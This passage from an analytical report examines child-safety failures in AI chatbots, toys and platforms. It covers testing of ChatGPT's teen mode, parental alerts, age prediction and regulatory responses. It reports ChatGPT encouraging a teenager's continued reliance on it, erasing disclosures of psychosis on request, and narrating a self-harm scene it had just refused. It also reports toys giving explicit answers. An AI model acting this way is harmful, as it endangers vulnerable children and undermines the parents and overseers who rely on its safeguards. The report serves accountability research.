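The new replies were about half as long as the old ones but harder to read. On matched prompts, the reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts included a question, usually to check whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. In one conversation, a tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, and ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory.

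### What the role-play filter missed

The filter caught "I want to kiss you" but not "Are you cheating on me?", which ChatGPT answered in the role of a partner. Role-play had already proved hard to filter in companion chatbots. ChatGPT also broke a rule it had just stated correctly when it refused to act out a scene in which a woman threatens to harm herself with a gun, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence.

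ChatGPT's friendliness hardly changed with the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," as it had before the launch. It usually suggested a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, but rarely when the teenager seemed too attached to ChatGPT. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared in chats of more than 150 messages, and none appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

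### Parental alerts

To test what triggers a parental alert, the institute created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent. Testers played four characters who explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, but no alerts arrived.

In the rest of the testing, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the subject. All four came from accounts that testers had used heavily for sensitive topics, so the institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

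OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. It said most of the tests "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", as quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI had told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but added this to its help pages only after the tests. The institute checked its accounts, found that some but not all had been linked for longer than that, and stood by its conclusions.

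OpenAI's objection is serious, because a lack of alerts on an account linked for less than three hours shows only that the feature was not yet on. The delay could also explain why older accounts produced alerts and new ones did not, without any rule about accumulated history. One of the later alerts concerned a conversation on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, which fits poorly with the idea that alerts require weeks of history, unless testers had already been using the account. But the delay can't explain the lack of alerts on accounts that had been linked for longer. The institute did not say how many of these there were, and how much the test proves depends heavily on that number.

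Sending more alerts would also carry risks. One of the institute's characters, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. In KIDBench, Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to questions in which a relative might be harming the child, and about a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without any caveat. A parental alert could likewise reach the person harming the child, because OpenAI can't easily tell which parents are safe to contact.

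### Teenagers registered as adults

The institute also tested age prediction, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT adapted its replies, telling one tester, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing" (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). None of the accounts switched to the teen mode.

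OpenAI's objection about linked accounts doesn't apply here. A week may be too short for a model that relies on long-term patterns, and a handful of test accounts can't establish an error rate. But repeated claims to be 13 should create some doubt about a user's age, and OpenAI says it applies the teen restrictions when in doubt. The model used the stated age in its replies, but apparently the system that chose the protections didn't take it into account. A parent who saw ChatGPT mention a child's age might reasonably assume that the teen mode was on.

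Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it has complete editorial independence, and its harsh verdict shows no sign of favouring OpenAI. Its methods are a better reason for caution, because it did not measure how far its human scorers agreed with one another and tested only accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area.

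### New lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, a week after the assessment appeared, eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those they had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The institute had complained that OpenAI published no safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check its promises. The lawsuits could force the company to hand over such data, including how often age prediction fails to identify a teenager and how often a parent gets no alert.

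## Why the failures recur: the explanations compared

The table compares the six cases. Several of the products changed over time, so the entries describe them at about the time of their best-known failures.

| Case | Source of the content | Where the filter acted | How the product knew a child was present | Who found the failure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Kids | Users' videos | On entry to the app, then after complaints | The whole app was for children | Advocacy groups, parents, journalists | More moderators, an optional allowlist |
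| Instagram and TikTok | Users' posts | In recommendations and search | Mostly the age the user gave | A coroner, a former employee, researchers | Teen Accounts on Instagram; time limits if a court approves them |
| Alexa | Web pages and outside developers, later an LLM | In the review of children's skills; few visible checks on web answers | A mode or profile that a parent had to turn on | Parents, researchers | Fixes to single answers and features |
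| Talking toys | Scriptwriters, later an LLM | In the script; later in the model's instructions and any checks on replies | The toy was sold for children | Security researchers, consumer groups, journalists | Withdrawals, one repair that lasted, sales pauses in two states |
| Companion chatbots | An LLM playing a character | In the model's training and instructions | The age the user gave or mentioned | Testers, journalists, bereaved parents | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors; Meta suspended its characters for teenagers |
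| ChatGPT | An LLM | In the model's training and in classifiers | The age the user gave, later a prediction | A campaign group, bereaved parents, researchers | Parental controls, age prediction, a teen mode |

Outsiders found the failure in every row. This is less damning than it looks, because the table contains only failures that became public. A fault that a company found in its own filter and quietly fixed would not appear here.

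### Technical limits

According to the technical explanation, companies improved their filters, but the range of things a product could show or say grew faster. Hello Barbie had thousands of lines, YouTube Kids may have had millions of videos, and an LLM can compose sentences that nobody has written before. The explanation fits Elsagate well, since the imitations matched real cartoons on every feature that software could easily check. It also fits the failures of Kumma and ChatGPT in long conversations, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible conversations.

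This explanation fits badly in three cases where a better classifier would not have helped, because the company already had the information it needed. Meta's AI assistant recognised self-harm searches that Instagram's search filter let through. If the Raines' complaint is right, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of their son's messages and no action followed. Alexa was running a child's profile when it asked to see what a four-year-old was wearing.

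Meta's chatbot rules are the clearest counterexample to the technical explanation, because they explicitly permitted romance with children. Technical limits may explain why Meta enforced its policies inconsistently, but not why staff wrote that permission. The same document made fine distinctions elsewhere. According to Global News, if a user asked for a picture of "kids fighting", the standards accepted a boy punching a girl in the face but not one small girl impaling another. Staff who could make that distinction could also have written a rule against romance with children.

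The scripted toys are evidence against the broader claim that any talking product for children will eventually say something terrible. One person could read all of Hello Barbie's lines in advance, and the complaints about the doll concerned hacking and privacy. Because it was scripted, however, the doll could not answer most of what a child might ask. A toymaker's claim that bad answers are unavoidable applies only to toys that can talk about anything, and the toymaker chose to sell one.

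Generated content should be easier to control in one respect. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that a platform producing troubling material itself was "technically" as well as morally different from one letting users post it. A company that owns a model can retrain it, an option YouTube doesn't have with its uploaders. FoloToy did not own a model, yet it made its bear behave much better within a year.

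### Products built for adults

YouTube wrote in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019) that its main site "has never been for kids under 13", and that it created YouTube Kids for this reason. It also said it was terminating thousands of under-13s' accounts every week, so it knew children were using the main site anyway. Instagram, Snapchat, Alexa and ChatGPT also began as general products and added protections for minors later. The newer toymakers put a model trained mainly for adults inside toys such as a bear or a rocket.

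This history explains why so many of the products relied on a stated age or on a parent changing a setting. It also explains the errors in several cases where the reply would have been acceptable to an adult. My AI's suggestion of candles is one example, and the Contixo cat's account of historical atrocities may be another.

But designing a product for children does not make it safe. YouTube Kids was a children's app from the start, the eight Alexa skills with inappropriate language were in the children's category, and Cayla was a doll that strangers could talk through. The explanation also gets weaker as a product ages. OpenAI understandably had no teen mode when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it did not launch one until August 2026. The original design can't account for most of that delay.

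### Commercial pressure and divided responsibility

James Bridle, whose 2017 essay helped make Elsagate widely known, blamed a violence "inherent in the combination of digital systems and capitalist incentives" (quoted in Techdirt, 2021). The incentives are easy to find. YouTube sold advertising in an app with a huge catalogue, Snap released My AI three months after ChatGPT appeared, and a toy is more appealing as a friend if it remembers the child.

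It is harder to show how much these incentives mattered, because every product in the table came from a company that wanted to make money, which leaves no comparison group. The closest may be the small, fully reviewed internet services of around 2002, which were also businesses but attracted few subscribers. Safe products could evidently exist under commercial pressure, and buyers bear some responsibility for their lack of popularity.

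Commercial pressure also contributed to some of the better repairs. Advertisers left YouTube in 2017, the year it announced its largest increase in moderators, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models before Kumma improved. Companies seem to respond to whoever can soon cost them money, which a child who hears something awful can seldom do. Commercial incentives explain the penny challenge less well. Amazon earned nothing by reading out that sentence. It wanted quick answers, but its researchers had found that models could consider some of the surrounding text with little delay.

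Divided responsibility as an explanation fits the toys best. A model maker, a toymaker, a retailer and a parent could each assume one of the others had checked the Kumma bear. It also fits Alexa's skills, which outside developers wrote and could change after Amazon had approved them. But Character.AI and OpenAI trained their own models, ran their own apps and set their own age rules, and their products failed too. Dividing responsibility may even have helped in Kumma's case, because FoloToy had a supplier that could punish it, while OpenAI has no such supplier.

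### Law aimed at data

According to the FTC staff guide, COPPA, the US children's data law, covers apps, smart speakers, voice assistants and connected toys. This one federal law therefore reached nearly every product for young children in the table. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The government's COPPA cases against YouTube and Amazon concerned tracking and voice recordings. Companies that made children's products had a strong legal reason to keep track of parental consent, but no comparable reason to measure how often children saw or heard unsuitable things.

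COPPA also gives companies some reason not to look closely at who uses their products. According to FTC staff, a general-audience service that asks visitors their age in a neutral way may rely on the answers even when they are wrong. Its duties under the law begin if it later learns that a particular user is under 13. COPPA does not protect teenagers, who make up most of the young people using Instagram or Character.AI.

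The CloudPets case weakens this explanation. COPPA requires companies to keep children's information secure, but the toy's maker still left a customer database online without a password. A law on content might have worked no better. Congress tried to restrict unsuitable content directly in 1996 and 1998, but those attempts largely failed in court, so the law's emphasis on data partly reflects the First Amendment's limits on regulating content.

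### No shared memory of failures

In late 2018, Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on what became the AI Incident Database. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because nobody had collected them in one place.

The model was commercial aviation. Air safety officials distinguish accidents, which cause substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns a crew member. Investigators study the technical and human causes of these events, and anyone designing or operating aircraft can search the findings in a database. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor gives the database part of the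 credit. Its share is unclear because aircraft, engines and training also improved.

McGregor's second model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list of more than 141,000 software security flaws. Each flaw has its own number, so people at different companies know they are discussing the same one. The AI Incident Database numbers its incidents the same way and attaches several press or academic reports to many of them.

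One of the paper's examples is a product manager specifying a recommender system for children. The manager would search the database, find Incident 1, YouTube Kids, and add requirements for the technology, marketing and moderation before anyone built the product. A year later, in *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, McGregor (2021) set a bolder goal for the database, which was to ensure that failures that happen because nobody imagined them "can only happen once".

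The toys are the best evidence for this explanation. GoLabs' panda produced explicit answers a year after Kumma had made headlines for the same fault, and a search before launch could have shown GoLabs the need to test long conversations. The explanation is weaker where a company repeated its own mistake, because the company didn't need a database to learn what had happened. YouTube had received complaints about its children's app since 2015. Amazon corrected Alexa's misuse of fact-checks, but a week later different questions produced the same type of error. Alilo's bunny failed the same kind of test twice.

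They may have needed a better account of why it happened. In aviation, expert investigators examine the aircraft and the crew's decisions, while the AI Incident Database depends mainly on public reporting. A journalist can record what a toy said to a child but usually can't find out which instruction, threshold or approval allowed it. Amazon never explained publicly what it changed after the penny challenge, so another company could learn little from the incident beyond blocking that one request.

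Companies could supply the missing causes, but they have mostly not done so. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to the law of negligence and defective products. A person who sues for damages has to prove harm, and an incident report is a record of harm. If engineers write an honest account of how their chatbot hurt a child, the child's lawyers may be able to obtain it and read it to a jury. The people best able to explain a failure therefore have a reason not to do so in writing. Companies still collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

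Governments could collect the accounts themselves, as they do for air crashes and bad reactions to medicines. McGregor thinks they find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws, because companies generally benefit from being warned about them. Reports of harm can increase powerful companies' liability. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and broaden the system later. This may be realistic, but it would delay reporting on most of the failures in the table, since few of them involved an attacker.

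### Lawyers and written records

Litigation over Meta's research provides some direct evidence for McGregor's account. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams considered four documents in which Meta researchers recounted their lawyers' advice. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, lawyers had advised the researchers to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators might use those findings. Another document described efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk.

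Communications with a lawyer are normally confidential, with an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Williams found probable cause to apply that exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

Two California courts considered the same documents but kept the advice confidential, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They saw no evidence that anyone had destroyed research, and one noted that the versions from before the lawyers' advice still existed. In July 2026 the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's order, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026).

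McGregor's argument hardly depends on which court was right. The Chamber, a business federation, defended this kind of advice by writing that lawyers routinely tell corporate clients to be careful with documents that an opponent might later obtain. If so, Meta is probably unusual only in that outsiders got to read about the advice.

Current and former Meta employees made similar allegations about research on the company's virtual reality products. They told Congress that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety studies, according to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Meta said the allegation rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Cayce Savage, one of the former researchers who testified, quotes and rejects that statement in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*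 (2025).

### The case for liability

Even if lawsuits stop companies from writing down their failures, the cases suggest that fewer lawsuits would not make children safer. Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Megan Garcia sued, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Meta's settlement with the states would put an independent auditor inside its compliance process for five years, a step that no press report had brought about.

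Publicity can also push a company to change without a lawsuit. As Senator Markey's office complained in its letter, Meta revised its chatbot rules only after Reuters exposed them. Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children, but when Global News carried the story, Meta had still not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged.

A single verdict is small relative to Meta's spending. Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026) puts the company's annual capital spending at more than $100 billion, so it spends the equivalent of its $4.2 million share of the March 2026 verdict in less than 25 minutes. The threat comes from the number of cases. McGregor counts roughly 2,000 lawsuits that were waiting on the outcome, and at $6 million each they would cost the defendants $12 billion. This is presumably why Bloomberg Government's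 *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) compared the companies' position to that of cigarette makers.

Lawsuits also expose records that companies would not have published. The public knows about the 377 flagged messages because the Raines sued. So liability discourages companies from creating records and forces them to disclose the ones they have. The discouragement may grow over time, as staff learn what not to write.

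Aviation has a partial answer that is not in McGregor's note. Families can sue an airline after a crash, but US law does not let them use the safety board's conclusions about the cause as evidence. They have to prove their case in other ways, which leaves investigators free to write candidly. A similar rule for AI incidents would keep the pressure on companies to pay for harm while removing some of the penalty for explaining it. The rule would depend on an independent body with the power to demand a company's records, and AI has no equivalent of the safety board.

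McGregor makes a more modest proposal, that companies have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating new legal risks. An engineer might receive an instruction to test every feature that a child profile blocks, with no account of the child whose case prompted it. This could work inside one company, but other companies would learn nothing from it, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from the editing that Williams objected to.

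### The sceptical view

All six explanations assume that the problem recurs. A sceptic could reply that the pattern reflects how the public hears about these products. A chatbot that correctly refuses a child's request does not make the news, and testers deliberately look for the worst replies. McGregor (2020) concedes that incidents with more reports are "typically more damaging, more sensational, or both", which makes the database a poor guide to how common any type of incident is.

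Growth in use can also hide improvement. Suppose a product answers a million children's questions a day and fails on one in 1,000. If use grows a hundredfold while the company cuts the failure rate to one in 50,000, each answer is fifty times less likely to fail, but the number of failures doubles from 1,000 a day to 2,000. Newspapers would then have twice as many failures to report.

YouTube's own figure, at least as Motherly reported it, supports the sceptic. Of the videos watched in YouTube Kids over a month, the company had removed less than 0.005%, or one in 20,000, after someone flagged them. If that is also the share of viewings, a child who watched 20 videos a day would see one of these videos less than once in 1,000 days. However, the figure does not count unsuitable videos that nobody flagged.

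*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a four-stage cycle of alarm about new media. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, the scientists start again from basic questions, and another technology arrives before they have finished. The paper's examples include radio and comic books. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children in a study of several hundred were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, and the resulting restrictions did not end the problem.

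Unfamiliarity may explain part of the alarm. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less likely to believe a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. A parent who watched hours of television as a child may not worry about television but still be horrified by a talking toy bear.

Together, these points make a good case against claims that products are getting worse or that they harm children on average. They give much less reason to dismiss the particular failures. Preston and Wertham made claims about what a medium did to children's minds, which are difficult to test. But a plush toy sold for three-year-olds should clearly not give explicit sexual answers, whatever one's theory of child development. FoloToy took the Kumma bear off sale and did not defend its replies as harmless.

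The sceptic is right that testers who search for the worst replies can exaggerate how often a filter fails. But this doesn't explain why 30 of Meta's 47 teen-safety tools were missing or easy to get around, or why more than half of the disturbing videos that researchers had labelled were still on YouTube years later.

Orben argues that each panic usually subsides when people start worrying about something newer. Worries about radio, for example, did not end because somebody proved that radio was safe. So if an old fear now seems quaint, that is weak evidence that it was wrong. Orben also criticises researchers for treating every technology as entirely new, and McGregor makes a similar complaint about companies.

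Five years later, *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opened with the inquest into Molly Russell's death. According to a University of Cambridge summary, Orben and Matias accuse technology companies of leaving safety research to poorly funded outsiders while obstructing access to the data. Some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety research without causal evidence of harm, and have also declined to fund the work of gathering that evidence. Because companies control most of the data, a lack of evidence of harm means little, and sceptics who cite Orben on panics should take this later argument seriously too.

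### What rate data would settle it

Counts aren't enough to choose between the sceptic's explanation and the others. YouTube said in 2019 that it had removed more than 800,000 videos for child-safety violations in three months. That number could rise because the filter improved, because uploaders behaved worse, or because there were more videos. It also doesn't measure how often children watched the videos before YouTube removed them.

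A useful figure would come from a random sample of what minors saw or heard. Reviewers outside the company would judge the sample by a fixed definition of unsuitable material, without knowing which product or year each item came from. The company would report the failure rate per reply or video and the share of children who met at least one failure in a month, since the average could be low even if a few children met many. It would also need to publish the overblocking rate, because otherwise it could lower its failure rate by refusing to discuss anything difficult.

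The samples would have to be large, because estimating a failure rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 failures. If one reply in 10,000 fails, finding 100 failures means checking about a million replies. Software could do most of the sorting, but people would still have to check a random sample of the replies it passed, because the classifier built by Papadamou and colleagues probably missed many disturbing videos.

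The explanations predict different patterns in such figures. If the sceptic is right, the failure rate per hour of use should fall from one generation of products to the next, even while reports of failures increase. If technical limits matter most, the rate should jump whenever a product can produce a wider range of content, then fall as filters improve to cover it. If companies don't learn from one another, a company's second product should start out safer than its first, but a newcomer's product should start out about as unsafe as its predecessors did. Comparing the first year of each product would be especially informative, but companies may no longer have the data for the older ones.

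The reviewers would need parents' consent, which could bias the sample, or software that removed identifying details first. Orben and Matias suggest public registries where people could report harm, similar to those for vehicle crashes. A registry could reveal a new type of failure quickly, but it would produce another count and not the number of uses needed to calculate a rate.

They also propose that regulators require less evidence of harm before trying out protections on a product if the company behind it obstructs independent research and does not disclose its own safety testing. The lawsuits currently give a company a reason not to calculate its failure rate, and this rule would give it a reason to disclose the rate.

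## Which lessons carried over and which were lost

The date a company added a protection is usually public, which allows a cruder comparison even without failure rates. A lesson carried over if a later product had the protection at launch, and was lost if the protection was already known but the company added it only after a new failure.

The test is lenient because it counts any protection present at launch, even one that works badly. It also leaves out products that launched with good protections and never made the news. But it does measure the habit Kurian criticised in an interview with the University of Cambridge, of letting companies "self-correct after children have been put at risk".

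### Ten protections

| Protection | Early example | Later products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental consent and limits on children's data | COPPA, 1998 | The law covered them, but the US government accused YouTube and Amazon of breaking it | Carried over, with breaches |
| Parental controls | YouTube Kids, 2015 | My AI, Character.AI and ChatGPT added them after launch | Lost in chatbots |
| A separate mode for minors | YouTube Kids, 2015 | Alexa+ has one; Character.AI and ChatGPT added theirs after launch | Mostly lost |
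| Refusal of explicit sexual content | Web filters of the 1990s | Grok and Miko 3 refused in PIRG's tests; Kumma, Alilo's bunny and GoLabs' panda did not | Mixed |
| Referral to crisis lines | Google's search engine, 2010 | ChatGPT gave referrals before the Raines sued; Character.AI added pop-ups the day Garcia sued | Mixed |
| An approved catalogue or script for the youngest | Reviewed internet services, by 2002 | Optional in YouTube Kids from 2018; absent from toys with an LLM | Lost |
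| Independent testing before sale | US rules for physical toys, 2008 | None of the products had to pass a test of its answers | Never adopted |
| Protection that doesn't rely on a truthful birth date | National Academies report, 2002 | Character.AI and ChatGPT added age assurance years after launch | Lost |
| Checks that parental tools work | Ordinary software testing | Outsiders found faults in Meta's tools and reported missing alerts from ChatGPT | Lost |
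| Published error rates | Filter tests, by 2002 | YouTube and Snap gave single percentages that outsiders could not check | Never adopted |

By late 2026 ChatGPT had parental controls, a teen mode, refusals of sexual role-play and crisis referrals, but these were not lessons carried over from earlier products. OpenAI added the controls almost three years after launch and the teen mode almost four years after, although YouTube Kids already offered examples of both.

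Amazon did better by keeping a children's mode when it rebuilt Alexa around an LLM. A company that can reuse its own accounts and settings has an easier job than a start-up, but it can still fail to apply what it has learned to a new product. Meta had been enrolling teenagers in Teen Accounts for almost a year when Reuters found that the company's chatbot standards allowed romantic conversations with children.

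Most companies knew that a product for children should refuse explicit sexual content. The toys that failed often refused it at first but produced it in longer conversations. Companies had applied the lesson in a form that suited web filters, which judged one page at a time, but not long conversations.

Independent testing is the most surprising omission, because toymakers already use it for other hazards. Since 2008, US law has required an outside laboratory to test children's products for dangers such as lead paint and small parts. In most states, however, a company can legally sell a talking toy without any outside testing of what it says to children.

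The National Academies committee warned about false ages in 2002. When eSafety, the Australian regulator, asked eight large services about the first half of 2024, it found that many still required only a self-declared age at sign-up, according to a statement carried by Medianet (2025).

### How a lesson gets from one company to another

Law seems to work fastest. In the UK, 32 services completed about 3 million age checks in the first half of 2025 and more than 69 million in the second half, after new legal duties took effect, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces those duties. Oliver Griffiths of Ofcom wrote to the government that the first year had shown how much "clarity in the law" helps companies comply (*Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, 2026).

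Laws mainly spread the safeguards they specify, and mostly among companies that a regulator is likely to notice. Around 90% of the busier pornography sites that Ofcom examined had introduced age checks by April 2026, compared with 25% or fewer of the least visited. Adoption could easily be just as uneven for AI toys, which come from more than a thousand manufacturers.

Lessons from court judgments have carried over less, because companies often settle before a verdict. Character.AI settled Garcia's case, so other chatbot makers have no verdict to study. A settlement normally binds only the companies that sign it. The states partly got around this in their deal with Meta by making some of the money depend on similar limits at YouTube and TikTok.

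Contracts between model makers and deployers passed on the requirement to protect children but not the knowledge of how to do it. OpenAI's policies did not stop FoloToy's Kumma toy from giving explicit answers. They mattered more afterwards, as OpenAI's grounds for cutting off FoloToy's access to its models.

Outside testers can reuse their questions from one product to the next. A toymaker could try PIRG's published questions on a toy in a few afternoons before launch. Retailers can base conditions of sale on such findings, as Amazon began to do with AI toys in late 2026.

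There is little evidence on how well experienced staff carry safety lessons from one technology to the next, though they should be good at it. Trust-and-safety teams write and enforce a company's rules on harmful content and behaviour. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022, the company cut these staff by about 30% worldwide and the engineers working on safety by about 80%, according to figures it gave eSafety. Meta and Google also made large layoffs in 2022 and 2023, but it isn't clear from their totals how many of those people worked on children's safety.

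Such cuts could help or hurt the safety of later products. The old company loses people who remember what went wrong, but a chatbot start-up can hire them. On the day Garcia sued, two years after its service opened, Character.AI said in an announcement that it had hired a head of trust and safety. Its founders had come from Google, which also employed the YouTube Kids team, but they were known for building language models and would have learned little about children's apps just from working at the same large company.

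Arturo Béjar went from working at Meta to testing its safety tools in public. Nobody seems to have tracked where most of the laid-off staff went, or whether the products they joined launched with better protections. Without that information, it is hard to say how much the layoffs contributed to the chatbot failures.

### The UK's rules

British rules turn some of the lost lessons into duties. The Age Appropriate Design Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has enforced since September 2021, requires companies to assess the risks of their data processing before launching a service that children are likely to use. It covers children under 18, whereas COPPA covers only those under 13.

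The code already applied when Snap launched My AI, but nobody outside the company had to approve its assessment before teenagers got the chatbot. The ICO publicly challenged Snap about eight months later.

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals with content directly. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them, and reassess those risks before making a significant change. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* describes how Ofcom reviews some of these assessments, but companies still write their own. In March 2026, Ofcom told six platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to test their products rigorously and enforce their minimum ages (Ofcom, 2026).

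Since July 2025, services that permit pornography or material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom judges a method by its accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness to different groups. It has ruled out self-declared age.

However, the Act has a large gap because its age-check requirement applies only if a service's terms allow one of these kinds of material. A platform that bans self-harm posts in its terms doesn't have to check ages to keep children from seeing them, even if its moderators miss many of them. The Act also doesn't require a service to set a minimum age.

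Early results on children's exposure are disappointing. Before the duties took effect, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom they had seen harmful content in the previous four weeks. In late 2025 the figure was 73%, which Ofcom treats as no real change. However, the share who had seen something that upset, scared or disturbed them fell from 29% to 24%.

The 70% and 73% figures count a child who saw one harmful post the same as a child who saw a hundred, so they would hardly change if every heavily exposed child saw half as many. They also cover bullying and hateful posts, which other children often write and age checks do little to stop. Still, the lack of improvement seems to have lasted. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing in November, the chair said Ofcom had found no significant change nine months after the duties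 began.

Some of the platforms may not know which users are children. Four of the nine social media services in Ofcom's sample relied first on age inference, which predicts age from behaviour much as OpenAI does. Ofcom estimated how many children used each service and compared that with the number of users to whom the service applied its child protections. For some services, the number of protected users was consistently lower than Ofcom's estimate. Part of the gap may come from children who watch without logging in, because Ofcom's estimates included them and the companies' figures generally didn't. Ofcom still suspected that some services had missed a significant proportion of their child users.

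Ofcom withheld the names of those services for confidentiality, so parents can't tell which ones to worry about. A regulator now has better evidence about errors than the public has had before, but the lesson about publishing error rates has not carried over.

On the four dating apps that Ofcom examined, the share of age-checked users later identified as under 18 was also reassuringly low, at less than 0.04%. Yet 12% of internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps in December 2025, the same share as before the duties began. The survey included only 118 teenagers that month, and a visit doesn't prove that someone passed the check. But the 0.04% figure includes only the children the apps caught, so it would also be low if the apps rarely looked for them.

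Deliberate evasion seems less common than weak checks. About 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom that they had used technical means in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Children may not admit to this in a survey, so the true figure is probably higher. Most services that used facial age estimation to restrict adult material on social media had skipped the basic safeguard of a second check for anyone who looks close to the age limit.

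The checks have been more effective for pornography. The UK's ten most popular pornography sites all had them by June 2026, as did 64 of the top 100. But 47% of the pornography sites that children visited in Ofcom's study had no checks, so children who want to see pornography can still find it. The law has made some large sites harder to enter but has not yet made the internet as a whole much safer for children.

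The UK government plans to ban under-16s from using certain social media, starting in spring 2027. In a letter published by DSIT, its technology department, the minister also promised to ban AI chatbots from offering sexually explicit content to under-18s. That would legally require a protection that several chatbot makers adopted only after a scandal.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia has moved faster, and since 10 December 2025 it has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. In eSafety's view, the law covers ten well-known services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty.

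Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. The Shepparton News reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, later called the law a success because the total had reached five million. Surveys of children suggest a much smaller effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) found that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in the first three months.

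Australia has roughly two million children of that age, so the drop amounts to about 200,000 children. Both figures can be right, because one child may have accounts on several platforms, and a child who loses four accounts out of five still has one. Some of the removed accounts were probably duplicates or long abandoned. But a government needs to count children rather than accounts to know how many children the law has affected.

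Use fell even less than account ownership. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that about eight in ten Australian teens were still using the platforms. A study of 408 teenagers in the British Medical Journal found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were, according to The News International's *Australia's teen social media ban fails, 85% still online* (2026). These figures are a poor measure of compliance, because the law restricts accounts and a child can watch many videos without one, but they are a better guide to what children might still see.

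Most of the children who kept their accounts didn't need a clever workaround. When eSafety asked why they still had an account, 50.2% said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said the account listed a false age, and 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Children could give more than one reason. Many accounts still depended on birth dates three months into a law written to end that reliance.

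The survey also found that the share of parents who didn't know their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, a possible side effect. Children who hide their use, or watch without an account, may lose the settings and parental links that come with a teenager's account. But the share of children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74%, which could make it easier for families to keep their children off it. The follow-up covered only about 1,000 parents and children, and three months is early to judge the effects.

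eSafety has since moved towards enforcement. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum penalty to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand evidence of what companies had done, including from the firms that supply their age checks, as AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reported. A Senate committee backed the bill in August, according to So (2026), in *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*. The power to demand evidence may matter more than the larger fine, because it would let someone check whether the tools work before a journalist does.

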